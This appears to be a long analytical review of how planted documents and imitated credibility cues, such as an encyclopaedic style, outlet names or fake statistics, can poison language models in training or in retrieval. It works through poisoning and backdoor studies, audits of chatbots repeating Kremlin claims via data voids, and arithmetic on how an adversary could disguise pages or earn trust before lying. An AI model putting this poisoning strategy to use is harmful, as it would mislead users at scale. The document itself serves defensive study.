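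Removing the false statements from later training didn't make the models give true answers again. Over 2,048 further training steps on text that didn't mention the countries, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. When the later text contained the true capitals instead, the models favoured the truth in 163 of 165 comparisons. Correct documents evidently have to outnumber the planted ones at some point for a model to return to the truth. Even then, the repair could be superficial. In a version where false statements had entirely replaced the true ones, correction restored the models' direct answers, but their accuracy in the guessing game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected by chance.

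A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation on a subject that was probably rare in a small model's earlier training data. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had charged 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires, while 183 people faced legal action of some kind. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. It produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected passages and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. The other 8 still contained the story of the arrests, which the passages agreed on and which would be more useful to a propagandist than the figure.

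Neither study measured what a credible source would have added. Churina and colleagues wrote their texts in five styles, including encyclopaedia, news and forum styles, but mixed them together, so we can't separate the effect of one style from that of another. Tian and Rizoiu's statements about capitals named no source, and the bushfire passages all derived from the same kind of post.

### What the figure of 250 documents measures

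The best-known result on volume seems to suggest instead that a small number of documents is enough. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in every model they tested with 250 documents, though 100 didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in the other tests. These included a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the second test, increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the German trigger.

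However, no clean document contained the trigger, so adding clean text did not contradict it. A claim about a real subject normally faces more competing text as the collection grows. The invented figures below show what happens to 250 planted documents if the collection grows twentyfold and the number of clean pages on each subject grows with it.

| Subject of the planted documents | Honest documents on it | Planted share | Planted share in a collection 20 times larger |
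|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger phrase | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An obscure bridge | 50 | 83% | 20% |
| A famous bridge | 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.1% |

For a well-attested fact, what matters is how many planted documents there are relative to other documents about the same subject. The size of the whole collection matters only insofar as it changes the number of those other documents. A data void is more like the trigger. If no honest page about a bridge exists, a fixed and fairly small number of planted pages may be enough to give a model of any size a false belief about it, although Souly and colleagues didn't test beliefs.

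Graf and colleagues provide a case in between. Without using a trigger, they planted comments that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often the models preferred the favoured company in new sentences. They report the planted text as a percentage of the data, but one can calculate the absolute amount from each model's size, since all the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

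| Planted tokens | Model (parameters) | Share of training data | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 0.28 million | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 0.60 million | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 0.52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had roughly similar effects, even when the larger model had trained on about ten times as much other text. The middle pair fits this pattern less well, and larger models may learn more from each document, so the results don't prove that only the amount of planted text matters. They do suggest that a near-constant number of planted documents can instill opinions as well as triggers. This is probably because few web pages say outright whether Citroën is better than Renault,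 so even a large collection contains little that directly contradicts the planted text.

These effects also weakened after the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and safety examples. The rise in the 1.3-billion-parameter model shrank from 11–19 points to about 3, though the smallest model kept more of the effect. People normally use models that have had this kind of fine-tuning, so results from pretraining alone probably overstate what an adversary would achieve.

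### How many posts make up for an encyclopaedia?

If source weights multiply the influence of each document, an adversary can make up for less credible sources with more documents, at a fixed rate. Suppose an encyclopaedia article counts 1.5 times as much as a forum post. Then 60 posts saying 1931 balance 40 articles saying 1913. Without source weights, 40 posts would be enough, and if an article counted ten times as much as a post, the adversary would need 400. Nobody has measured this rate for real sources, because the experiments on volume didn't vary the source, and the main experiment on real institutions varied their names only when each claim had 40,000 documents behind it.

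In the experiment with imperfect tags, a tag with a good enough record outweighed the documents that contradicted it, so agreement among documents isn't always decisive. But the tag's influence came from agreement on many other definitions, which an adversary would find harder to arrange than agreement on one claim.

A historian would count fifty posts copied from the same blog as one source. Ordinary training computes a separate loss for each copy, so each one pushes the model in the same direction again. Developers remove exact and near duplicates, but differently worded versions of the same falsehood can survive. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse a model's preference between sources, which suggests a similar weakness when models read documents in a prompt.

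How well an adversary can make up for a poor source with volume therefore depends mostly on how much honest text there is to outweigh. Changing what a model learns about the capital of France would take an enormous number of pages, and without a credible source it could be hopeless. The date of the Karsten Bridge might appear on only a dozen honest pages. Even if each of them counted ten times as much as a forum post, 120 coordinated posts would match them, though so few posts might not be enough for the model to learn either date reliably.

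## Do credible-looking sources sway models that read documents while answering?

Nobody has measured how many forum posts outweigh an encyclopaedia article in training, but several studies have measured something similar for documents in a prompt. If a model favours one source over another in its prompt without being told to, the preference must come from its earlier training. Schuster and colleagues also think that training data reflects people's judgements of credibility and that models learn those judgements implicitly.

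But such a preference doesn't show how the model would learn from new text. A model might favour newspapers in a prompt because thousands of pages describe them as more reliable than social media, and still change its weights just as much when it trains on a social media post as on a newspaper article. Studies of prompts can show which source cues a model has learned to use, but researchers need direct tests to find out whether those cues also affect further training, and the few such tests so far have had conflicting results.

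### Preferences between sources

Schuster and colleagues started from 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. One table might give a person's eye colour as blue and another as hazel. The models had no earlier knowledge of the answers because the entities were fictional, and writing style couldn't influence them because the facts were all in tables. The sources were fictional too. They included newspapers such as the Herald of an invented town, government agencies such as a civil registry, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

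The measure compares a model's answers with and without the sources:

preference for source X = P(X's answer, sources shown) − P(X's answer, no sources shown)

Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source, and 0.67 when a civil registry is the source for blue and a social media user is the source for hazel. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 0.15. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any bias the model has toward the answer "blue" itself. Schuster and colleagues also showed models every pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour the table in a particular position.

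All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and overall the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Each model also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Eleven models produced the same order when they could also answer "Can't be answered".

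None of these sources exists, so their advantage came from the kind of name they had, not from a record of accuracy. Anyone can make up such a name, so the experiment comes close to directly measuring how much imitating a credible source gains in a prompt. In one small model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, whether a table had a source mattered much more than what kind of source it was. A government source had an advantage of 29.6 points over a table with no source, but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

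The names of real outlets also strongly affect how credible models judge them to be. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied seven models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", which is positive when the model favours "Yes". In their main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the average log-odds ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. Showing only an outlet's logo, with its name hidden, produced a similar ranking.

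The order largely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets (rank correlation 0.88). The comparison covered only eight outlets, so the true agreement could be much weaker. The clearest exception was the *Daily Mail*, which the website rates low and the model rated as mildly credible.

### Does the source outweigh the content?

Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table gives the average log-odds that the model answered "Yes", with the equivalent probability in brackets.

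| Outlet | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| High credibility | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Low credibility | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

A poorly sourced article from a respected outlet scored as more credible than a well-sourced article from a tabloid. Overall, the outlet had 1.79 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. But the question asked whether the *source* was credible, so basing the answer mainly on the outlet isn't obviously a mistake. Other wordings reduced the spread between outlets from about 11 to between 3 and 5, and the ratio of 1.79 may depend on the wording too.

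Comparing the cues with each other is more useful, because Liao and Cao tested every cue on the same question. They divided each cue's effect by the effect of the article's sourcing, so a ratio above 1 means the cue mattered more than the sourcing.

| Source cue | Lowest and highest ratio in seven models | Models with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name | 0.44–3.44 | 5 |
| Domain name in the address bar | 0.06–3.13 | 4 |
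| Page layout | 0.21–1.12 | 1 |
| Famous journalist's byline | 0.05–0.55 | 0 |
| Named expert in the text | 0.03–0.16 | 0 |

This may help explain why famous institutions had no effect in *Believe It or Not*, where the training documents only mentioned them. In Liao and Cao's experiment, mentioning an expert also had almost no effect, while the outlet's name was the strongest cue in most models. The parallel is only suggestive, because *Believe It or Not* changed the models' weights, while Liao and Cao put screenshots in the prompt.

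A text can also gain influence without a famous name, just by reading like careful analysis. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The experimenters varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate. The analyst might give only a figure, or add a plausible method, with or without statistics. In one version the method was the same but the statistics were impossible. They measured the analyst's influence as

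influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

Influence is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one example, the others' estimates averaged about 82% and the analyst's was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. With 2,400 customers, a real interval would be about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, then gave a final estimate of 52% to 55%, which is an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

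The next table shows the analyst's average influence when all the other sources disagreed.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Much of this influence came from the description of the method, which was sound in both cases, so a fairer baseline is the same description without statistics. Compared with that baseline, adding impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Not all technical language had this effect, however. An analyst who described a method that didn't suit the problem had hardly more influence than one who gave only a figure.

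Pradhan and Goley suggest that this tendency comes from the training data. Analytical terms are a good sign of quality in published text, and published statistics are almost always consistent, so checking the numbers would rarely help a model predict such text. In the terms used here, the language of careful analysis would be a reliability signal that a liar can copy without doing the analysis. They didn't test how the models acquired the tendency, but they found that two of the models represented the style of the method similarly across subjects. When a source was presented alone, the models' activations also indicated whether its statistics were valid, but in the four-source chat that signal fell to about chance.

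### Copies and company

Repetition can outweigh a source's standing even when it adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the most preferred kind of source, against social media users, the least preferred, and gave the social media side more support in three ways. The shift in the table is the average change in preference.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift (percentage points) |
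|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, the models still favoured the government's version, although two people supported the other one. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models' answers, while the number of people supporting it had little effect. Models could also favour a repeated table with no source over a single table with one.

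Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then tried training. They kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B fixed and trained another to match its answers, whether or not a table was repeated. The quantity they minimised was

0.2 × D(fixed copy without repetition, trained copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(fixed copy without repetition, trained copy with repetition)

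Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two copies give the answers identical probabilities. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second stops repetition from changing them. A further 200 training steps used only the first term. The next table shows results for this training combined with a prompt to consider credibility. Its last column subtracts the effect of repetition from the original preference, so a negative number means that the model favors the repeated version.

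| Government agency against | Version | Preference without repetition | Effect of repeating the other side | Preference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | original | 29.6 | 45.9 | −16.3 |
| No source | trained and prompted | 21.5 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Social media user | original | 3.4 | 33.2 | −29.8 |
| Social media user | trained and prompted | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

The method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. It also worked for kinds of source that weren't in the training examples, which covered only newspapers and private individuals. Schuster and colleagues tested only one repetition, though. The government's remaining advantage over a social media user is so small that a third copy might remove it. The results also come from one small model choosing between two answers. The researchers don't know whether the method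 works with ordinary web pages, where copies differ in wording and a system can't simply delete duplicates.

The larger number of sources doesn't always have more influence on a model's answer, though. In Pradhan and Goley's chats, an analyst with a good-looking method could move a model's answer most of the way from that of three other sources to the analyst's own. This may be because the other sources didn't repeat the same text, or because a description of a method is a stronger cue than an agency's name. Neither study varied both repetition and the type of cue, so it isn't clear which matters more.

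Presentation mattered most when no other source agreed with the analyst, and much less when others did. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a model's estimate has less room to move towards the analyst's when other sources already support it. But Pradhan and Goley found the same pattern inside Qwen 32B. They scrambled the words that presented the analyst's claim, then restored the model's normal activations one layer at a time to see how much of the original estimate came back. Those words had a large effect when the analyst was alone and almost none when most sources agreed with the analyst. A credible style would therefore help someone planting a claim most when the other documents an assistant reads contradict it.

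### Models often recognise a poor source and use it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, distinguished recognising a bad source from acting on that knowledge. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. Each document came with a web address or a label. They warned the models not to use untrustworthy sources and added about 15 irrelevant documents to make the task more like a web search.

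In the first task, only one document contained the answer, and its source was untrustworthy, so the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the unreliable document. The ranges below cover different sources or pairs of sources.

| Model | Used the only source, though untrustworthy | Failed to give the reliable source's figure | Used the unreliable source in a summary |
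|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |

When asked directly, all the models could identify which sources were more trustworthy. They could usually choose the better of two sources, but most accepted a bad source when it was the only one. The single-source case is a small data void, and a model's ranking of sources gave little protection there. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates may be out of date. The difference between choosing the better source and declining a bad one is more informative than the exact figures.

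Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real news articles, pairing Reuters reports with articles on the same events from websites that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a harmless contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% on these articles, compared with 20.3% on the generated documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written in a news style. That would fit with mimicry working, but the two tests also differ in other ways, and most of Gemini's errors on the real articles were "I don't know" answers, which it gave in 22% of cases.

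Models also often failed to question an impossible statistic that they could identify when asked to review it. When given only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. In the four-source chat, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it only 12% to 29% of the time, and even when they did, they often followed the analyst. The other two impossible statistics were harder to spot. At most 23% of reviews identified the one that required knowledge of a particular statistical test.

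Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict how it behaves. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behavior in 195 combinations of models and sources. When asked directly, models expressed a stronger preference in the same direction as their behavior in 139 combinations and the opposite preference in 38.

Instructions sometimes reduce the influence of an outlet's reputation. When Liao and Cao told their main model to weigh only the evidence in an article and ignore the outlet, the difference between respected outlets and tabloids fell by 89%, and the model became much more sensitive to the quality of the sourcing. The model could evidently already assess the article but gave that assessment little weight by default. However, in earlier work that Liao and Cao cite, Khan and colleagues found that source preferences persisted in twelve text models despite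 explicit instructions to ignore them.

A general request to think critically made no meaningful difference to the influence of the impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley also tested a prompt that told the models to check whether the numbers were consistent, and another that listed the exact checks to make. They conclude that such prompts produce only general scepticism, because in every model where impossible statistics had less influence, valid ones did too. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for Claude Opus 4.5, where the request to check for consistency cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. For Qwen 32B, the list of checks increased the influence of both.

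### Do real campaigns show the effect?

Real propaganda sometimes comes with a credible-sounding source. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, supported a false story about President Zelenskyy and cryptocurrency mining in one answer. It cited an alleged months-long investigation by "r-FBI", a name that resembles the FBI's. The name may have helped the story pass as credible, but nobody tested whether the model would have rejected the same story from a source with an ordinary name.

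Larger audits count how often assistants cite or repeat such material. In one of the more careful ones, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. About 8% (34 answers) referred to the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories, and only four of those used it to support the claim. The company NewsGuard had earlier reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise that figure because NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, chose obscure topics, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

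The references to the network came from prompts about obscure details that mainstream media hadn't covered. Three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and none of the 34 came from these. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids rather than deliberate "grooming" of models. The evidence for data voids is good, but both explanations could be true. A campaign that writes about events nobody else covers would produce this pattern, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody can create a data void on purpose.

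In the autumn of 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* examined only data voids. Researchers questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. The results cover 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
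|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

About 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's therefore presented the claim as true. These rates are much higher than the 5% in the previous audit, but the researchers chose the topics because they lacked good coverage. The results show what can happen in such a data void, but they don't measure how often users encounter one. There was also no comparison group of well-covered topics, so we can't tell how much the lack of coverage contributed to these rates.

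One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it hadn't. Mistral gave eight different answers. Some stated the capture as fact, some attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, and at least one found no evidence for it. Claude repeated the ministry's claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments tended to prefer government sources, and a defence ministry is one. But the ministry's claim was also the only account available, so the answers can't show whether its official status mattered.

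The Global Disinformation Index recommends using lists to exclude known hostile sites from search results. It has an interest in this conclusion, because its stated aim is to disrupt the business of making money from harmful content, and exclusion lists are a standard tool for that. Its own test only partly supports the recommendation. With a list of 191 sites, the number of Claude's answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the claim didn't fall. It was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference in either direction.

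Thin coverage can't fully explain why models cite hostile-state sources. In the audit of Latvia's 2026 election, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found such sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, most often on well-documented topics. Most were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of hostile citations, so disguise seems to have played little part. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. The pattern wasn't unique to Latvia, since Russian-language answers about Sweden's election that year cited hostile-state sources at a rate of 20.9%.

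### Why the audits can't show learned trust

These results seem to come mainly from what the assistants retrieved. In Latvia, the assistants cited hostile-state sources far less often in English and Latvian than in Russian, so a general trust in Russian state media can't explain the higher rate in Russian. A search in Russian returns more Russian state media. The rate also didn't rise before the election, though it might have if a campaign had been flooding the web with new material.

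The wording of a question can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. In October 2025, ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reported on how four chatbots answered questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such citations. The biased wording probably steers the search towards pages that use similar terms, without any change in the model.

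The case is clearer for Volnoye, where the claim almost certainly came from pages the assistants found while answering. Claude quoted Russian reports from July 2026, and Mistral's answers described the situation "as of August 2026". A developer would hardly have had time to collect the reports, train a model on them and release it.

Removing the hostile sites on the exclusion list didn't reduce agreement with the claims. This would be expected if the claims were already in the weights, but unlisted sites could also have carried the same stories, or the questions could have suggested their own answers. Running the same questions with web search turned off would help separate these possibilities, though only for claims old enough to be in the training data.

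Even an answer given without search wouldn't prove learned source trust. The model might have absorbed the claim because many pages repeated it or few contradicted it, with no help from a credible source. To detect source trust, researchers would need to know which pages were in the training data and compare similar claims from credible-looking and ordinary pages. None of these audits made such a comparison, and the developers of most commercial assistants don't publish their training data. An open model with public training data, such as OLMo, would be a better subject.

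## When does weighing sources reduce an adversary's influence, and when does it add to it?

Nobody has measured the source weight of a real publisher in training, but simple arithmetic can show when source weights would protect a language model and when they would help an adversary. The additive model below uses invented numbers. It assumes that each document supports one date for the Karsten Bridge, that the document's source multiplies its influence by a fixed amount, and that these influences add up.

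### The break-even point

Suppose p planted documents date the bridge to 1931 and q honest ones date it to 1913. Some documents carry a trusted cue, such as an encyclopaedic style. A document with the cue has weight H, and one without it has a smaller weight L. If the language model ignored sources, every document would have a weight of 1. A share m of the planted documents and a share t of the honest ones carry the cue, so

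support for 1931 = p × [mH + (1 − m)L]

support for 1913 = q × [tH + (1 − t)L]

Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of the false date:

odds = (p/q) × [mH + (1 − m)L] ÷ [tH + (1 − t)L]

A language model that ignored sources would have odds of p/q, so the factor after p/q is the effect of weighing them. That factor is below 1 exactly when m is smaller than t. Weighing sources therefore reduces the adversary's influence when the cue is rarer among planted documents than among honest ones. The number of documents doesn't affect this break-even point, and neither do the weights, which only determine the size of the effect.

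With H = 3 and L = 0.5, if 80% of the honest documents carry the cue, source weights multiply the false date's odds by 0.2 when no planted document has the cue and by 1.2 when all of them do. If only 10% of the honest documents carry it, the factors are about 0.67 and 4. For each factor, the table shows how many planted pages would match 20 honest ones. Without source weights, the number is always 20.

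| Honest pages with the cue | No planted page has it | Half have it | All have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 100 | 29 | 17 |
| 2 of 20 | 30 | 9 | 5 |

When most honest pages carry the cue, source weights multiply the effort needed to plant an undisguised lie by five and only slightly reduce the effort needed to plant a fully disguised one. When few honest pages carry it, the weights give little protection and a disguise is very effective. An adversary who can choose the subject will prefer the second situation. It probably arises in subjects that knowledgeable people write about mostly on forums and personal pages, such as many hobbies, local matters and technical faults. Source weights could therefore protect a language model on most subjects and still make it easier to poison on the ones an adversary picks.

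Disguising every planted page always multiplies its support by H/L, which is 6 here, so amplification is the same in both rows of the table. In the first row, though, most of that gain only makes up for the support a plain page loses by looking unreliable.

Many adversaries won't disguise their pages. Suppose each campaign disguises all of its pages or none, and measure the effect of source weights by the average change in log odds, so that a doubling and a halving of the odds cancel out. If 16 of 20 honest pages carry the cue, the weights help on average unless about 90% of campaigns use the disguise. If 2 of 20 carry it, the weights do harm on average once about 23% of campaigns use the disguise.

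The real weights may be much closer together than 3 and 0.5. If H were 1.2 and L were 0.9, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.3 even in the table's worst case, where all of the adversary's pages carry the cue and only 2 in 20 honest pages do.

### When there is no honest page

In a data void q is zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The planted pages have all the support that any document gives, so source weights can't change their share of it. They can still affect whether the language model learns the false date at all or goes on guessing. Suppose the guesses have a fixed amount of support, g:

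probability of the false date = S ÷ (S + g), where S = p × [mH + (1 − m)L]

With 20 planted pages and g at 50, a language model that ignored sources would give the false date a probability of 29%. Weighting sources would reduce this to 17% if the planted pages were plain and raise it to 55% if they were disguised.

The break-even point also moves. Without honest pages for comparison, weighing sources helps only if the average weight of the planted pages is below 1, which means

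m < (1 − L) ÷ (H − L)

For weights of 3 and 0.5, the limit is 20%. If the language model gave trusted sources the same large bonus but barely penalised the rest, with L at 0.9, the limit would fall to about 5%. In a data void, then, even a small amount of mimicry can make such a bonus harmful.

### What happens when everyone copies the cue

This section has so far treated the weights given to sources as fixed, but a language model learns them from data that may include the imitations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the difference between the effects of their two tags shrank as the tags became less accurate, and disappeared when the tags carried no information. Widespread imitation should similarly weaken a real cue's effect.

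Suppose the training data contains 1,000 documents in an encyclopaedic style, 950 of them accurate, and that text without the style is accurate half the time. Suppose also that H falls linearly from 3 when 95% of documents in the style are accurate to 0.5 when half are. The table shows the effect of adding false documents that imitate the style. Its last two columns give the factor by which source weights multiply the odds of the false date.

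| Imitations added | Accurate documents with the cue | H | Full disguise, 10% of honest pages have the cue | No disguise, 80% of honest pages have the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 79% | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 63% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 900 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Imitating a trusted source becomes less effective as the imitations accumulate, because the model learns to give that source less weight. But this also removes the model's protection against undisguised lies. With 900 imitations, a careful encyclopaedia article has no more weight than an anonymous post, so honest publishers lose influence too.

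A small campaign barely affects the cue it exploits. Twenty imitations would lower the accuracy of the style from 95% to 93% and its weight from 3 to 2.9, so each adversary has little reason to hold back, even if together they ruin the cue. The model can also lower the cue's weight only when other text contradicts the imitations. False pages about subjects that nobody else covers would not reduce the cue's measured accuracy, so they could keep exploiting it on those subjects.

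### If the planted text arrives late

The correction may also come too late. In the main tag experiment, the source weights from the first stage lasted through the second, where nothing contradicted the new definitions. A poisoning campaign that enters the data near the end of training could benefit from the trust that honest text has earned for the source over the whole run, and fewer documents would remain to correct the planted claim.

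Source weights can change quickly if later data contains the relevant evidence, as when Li and colleagues erased the preference for newspaper style. But their data dealt almost entirely with that preference, while a developer's late data covers a vast range of subjects and might contradict only a few of the imitations. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a source's weight falls after the source starts publishing false claims. The speed would hardly matter for a campaign of 20 pages, since even an immediate correction would lower the weight by only 0.1, but it could determine whether the disguise works for a campaign of thousands of pages.

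### Three ways to gain a source's trust

An adversary could copy a trusted source's surface cues, place text inside the source itself, or build a record of accuracy before lying. These routes require different resources, and they differ in who is trusted less once the lies become apparent.

| Route | What it requires | When trust begins | Whose source weight suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying surface cues | a cue that outsiders can reproduce | at once | everyone who uses the cue |
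| Placing text inside a trusted source | access, such as a comment section | at once | the host |
| Earning a record | many accurate statements | after the language model has trained on them | mainly the adversary |

Copying cues takes the least effort, but it works only for cues that are both easy to copy and influential. The famous institutions in *Believe It or Not* were easy to mention but had no effect. An adversary who places text inside a source can use cues that outsiders normally can't copy, such as a respected domain name, as long as the language model gives everything on the page the same weight as the host.

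Earning a record of reliability takes longer than imitating a trusted source. But a filter that looks for fakes would find nothing before the adversary's first lie, because the source really has been reliable up to then.

### Telling the truth in order to lie later

Economists studied this strategy long before language models existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone with unknown motives. Because only actions can demonstrate reliability, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The theory also identifies situations in which a person benefits from exploiting that reputation. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a time, as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) put it in *Reputation Pays*, which applies the idea to politics.

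A simplified example shows how quickly an accurate record can build trust. A reader thinks a new website is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Honest sites are always right, and the reader assumes that dishonest ones are right half the time. Each accurate statement then doubles the odds that the site is honest, and after five of them the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. A single false statement would reduce the probability to zero, so a dishonest site has reason to save its first lie for a claim that matters.

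Real sources make honest mistakes, which makes lies harder to detect. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to people whose private information is imperfect. The public then can't be sure whether a wrong announcement was a lie or an error, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. In the website example, suppose honest sites are right 90% of the time. An accurate statement now multiplies the odds that the site is honest by 1.8, and a false one divides them by 5. Five accurate statements bring the reader's trust to 95%. One lie then lowers it to 79%, and three more accurate statements raise it to 96%. The site could keep telling one lie in every four statements without losing the reader's trust.

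The reader in this example is naive, because a person who understood the site's incentives would become more careful when the stakes were high. The reader in Sobel's theory considers the other side's possible motives. A language model learns to predict text, so it would presumably develop such caution only if its training data contained enough sources that were accurate on small matters and false on large ones. In this respect, a language model may be an easier target than the people in Sobel's theory.

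Reputation also has a calculable value in a related model by Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*. A decision-maker wants to know whether a statement is true and begins at 50%. With probability r, the adviser is honest and reports private information that is correct with probability a. Otherwise, the adviser is biased and always calls the statement true, which is much like a propagandist with one message. When neither kind of adviser has a future reputation to protect, the decision-maker who hears "true" should believe the statement with probability

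(1 − r + ra) ÷ (2 − r)

If a is 0.9, a message from an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 raises belief from 50% to 63%, while the same message from an adviser with a reputation of 0.9 raises it to 83%. A biased adviser who expects to be consulted again therefore has a reason to give less biased advice now. Morris calls this the discipline effect. For training data, it would mean that an adversary who is still earning trust adds accurate documents, which benefit everyone until the adversary starts adding false ones.

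Morris also found that reputation can make honest advisers less truthful. If telling the truth would make an honest adviser seem biased, the adviser may lie to keep influence over later decisions. Honest publishers could face a similar temptation if they knew language models gave less weight to sources that disagree with the consensus.

### An attack on a system that rates its contributors

Crowdsourcing provides an experimental test of this strategy. A company pays many people, usually called workers, to label items such as photographs, then combines their answers. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, studied attacks on the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method that gives reliable workers more influence. It starts without knowing either the correct labels or the workers' reliability, and alternates between two steps:

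1. Estimate each item's correct label, giving more influence to workers with higher estimated reliability.
2. Estimate each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with those labels.

Agreement with others thus determines a worker's influence, much as agreement with other text determines a source weight. For items with two possible labels, a worker who is equally reliable on both adds the following amount to the log-odds of the label they choose:

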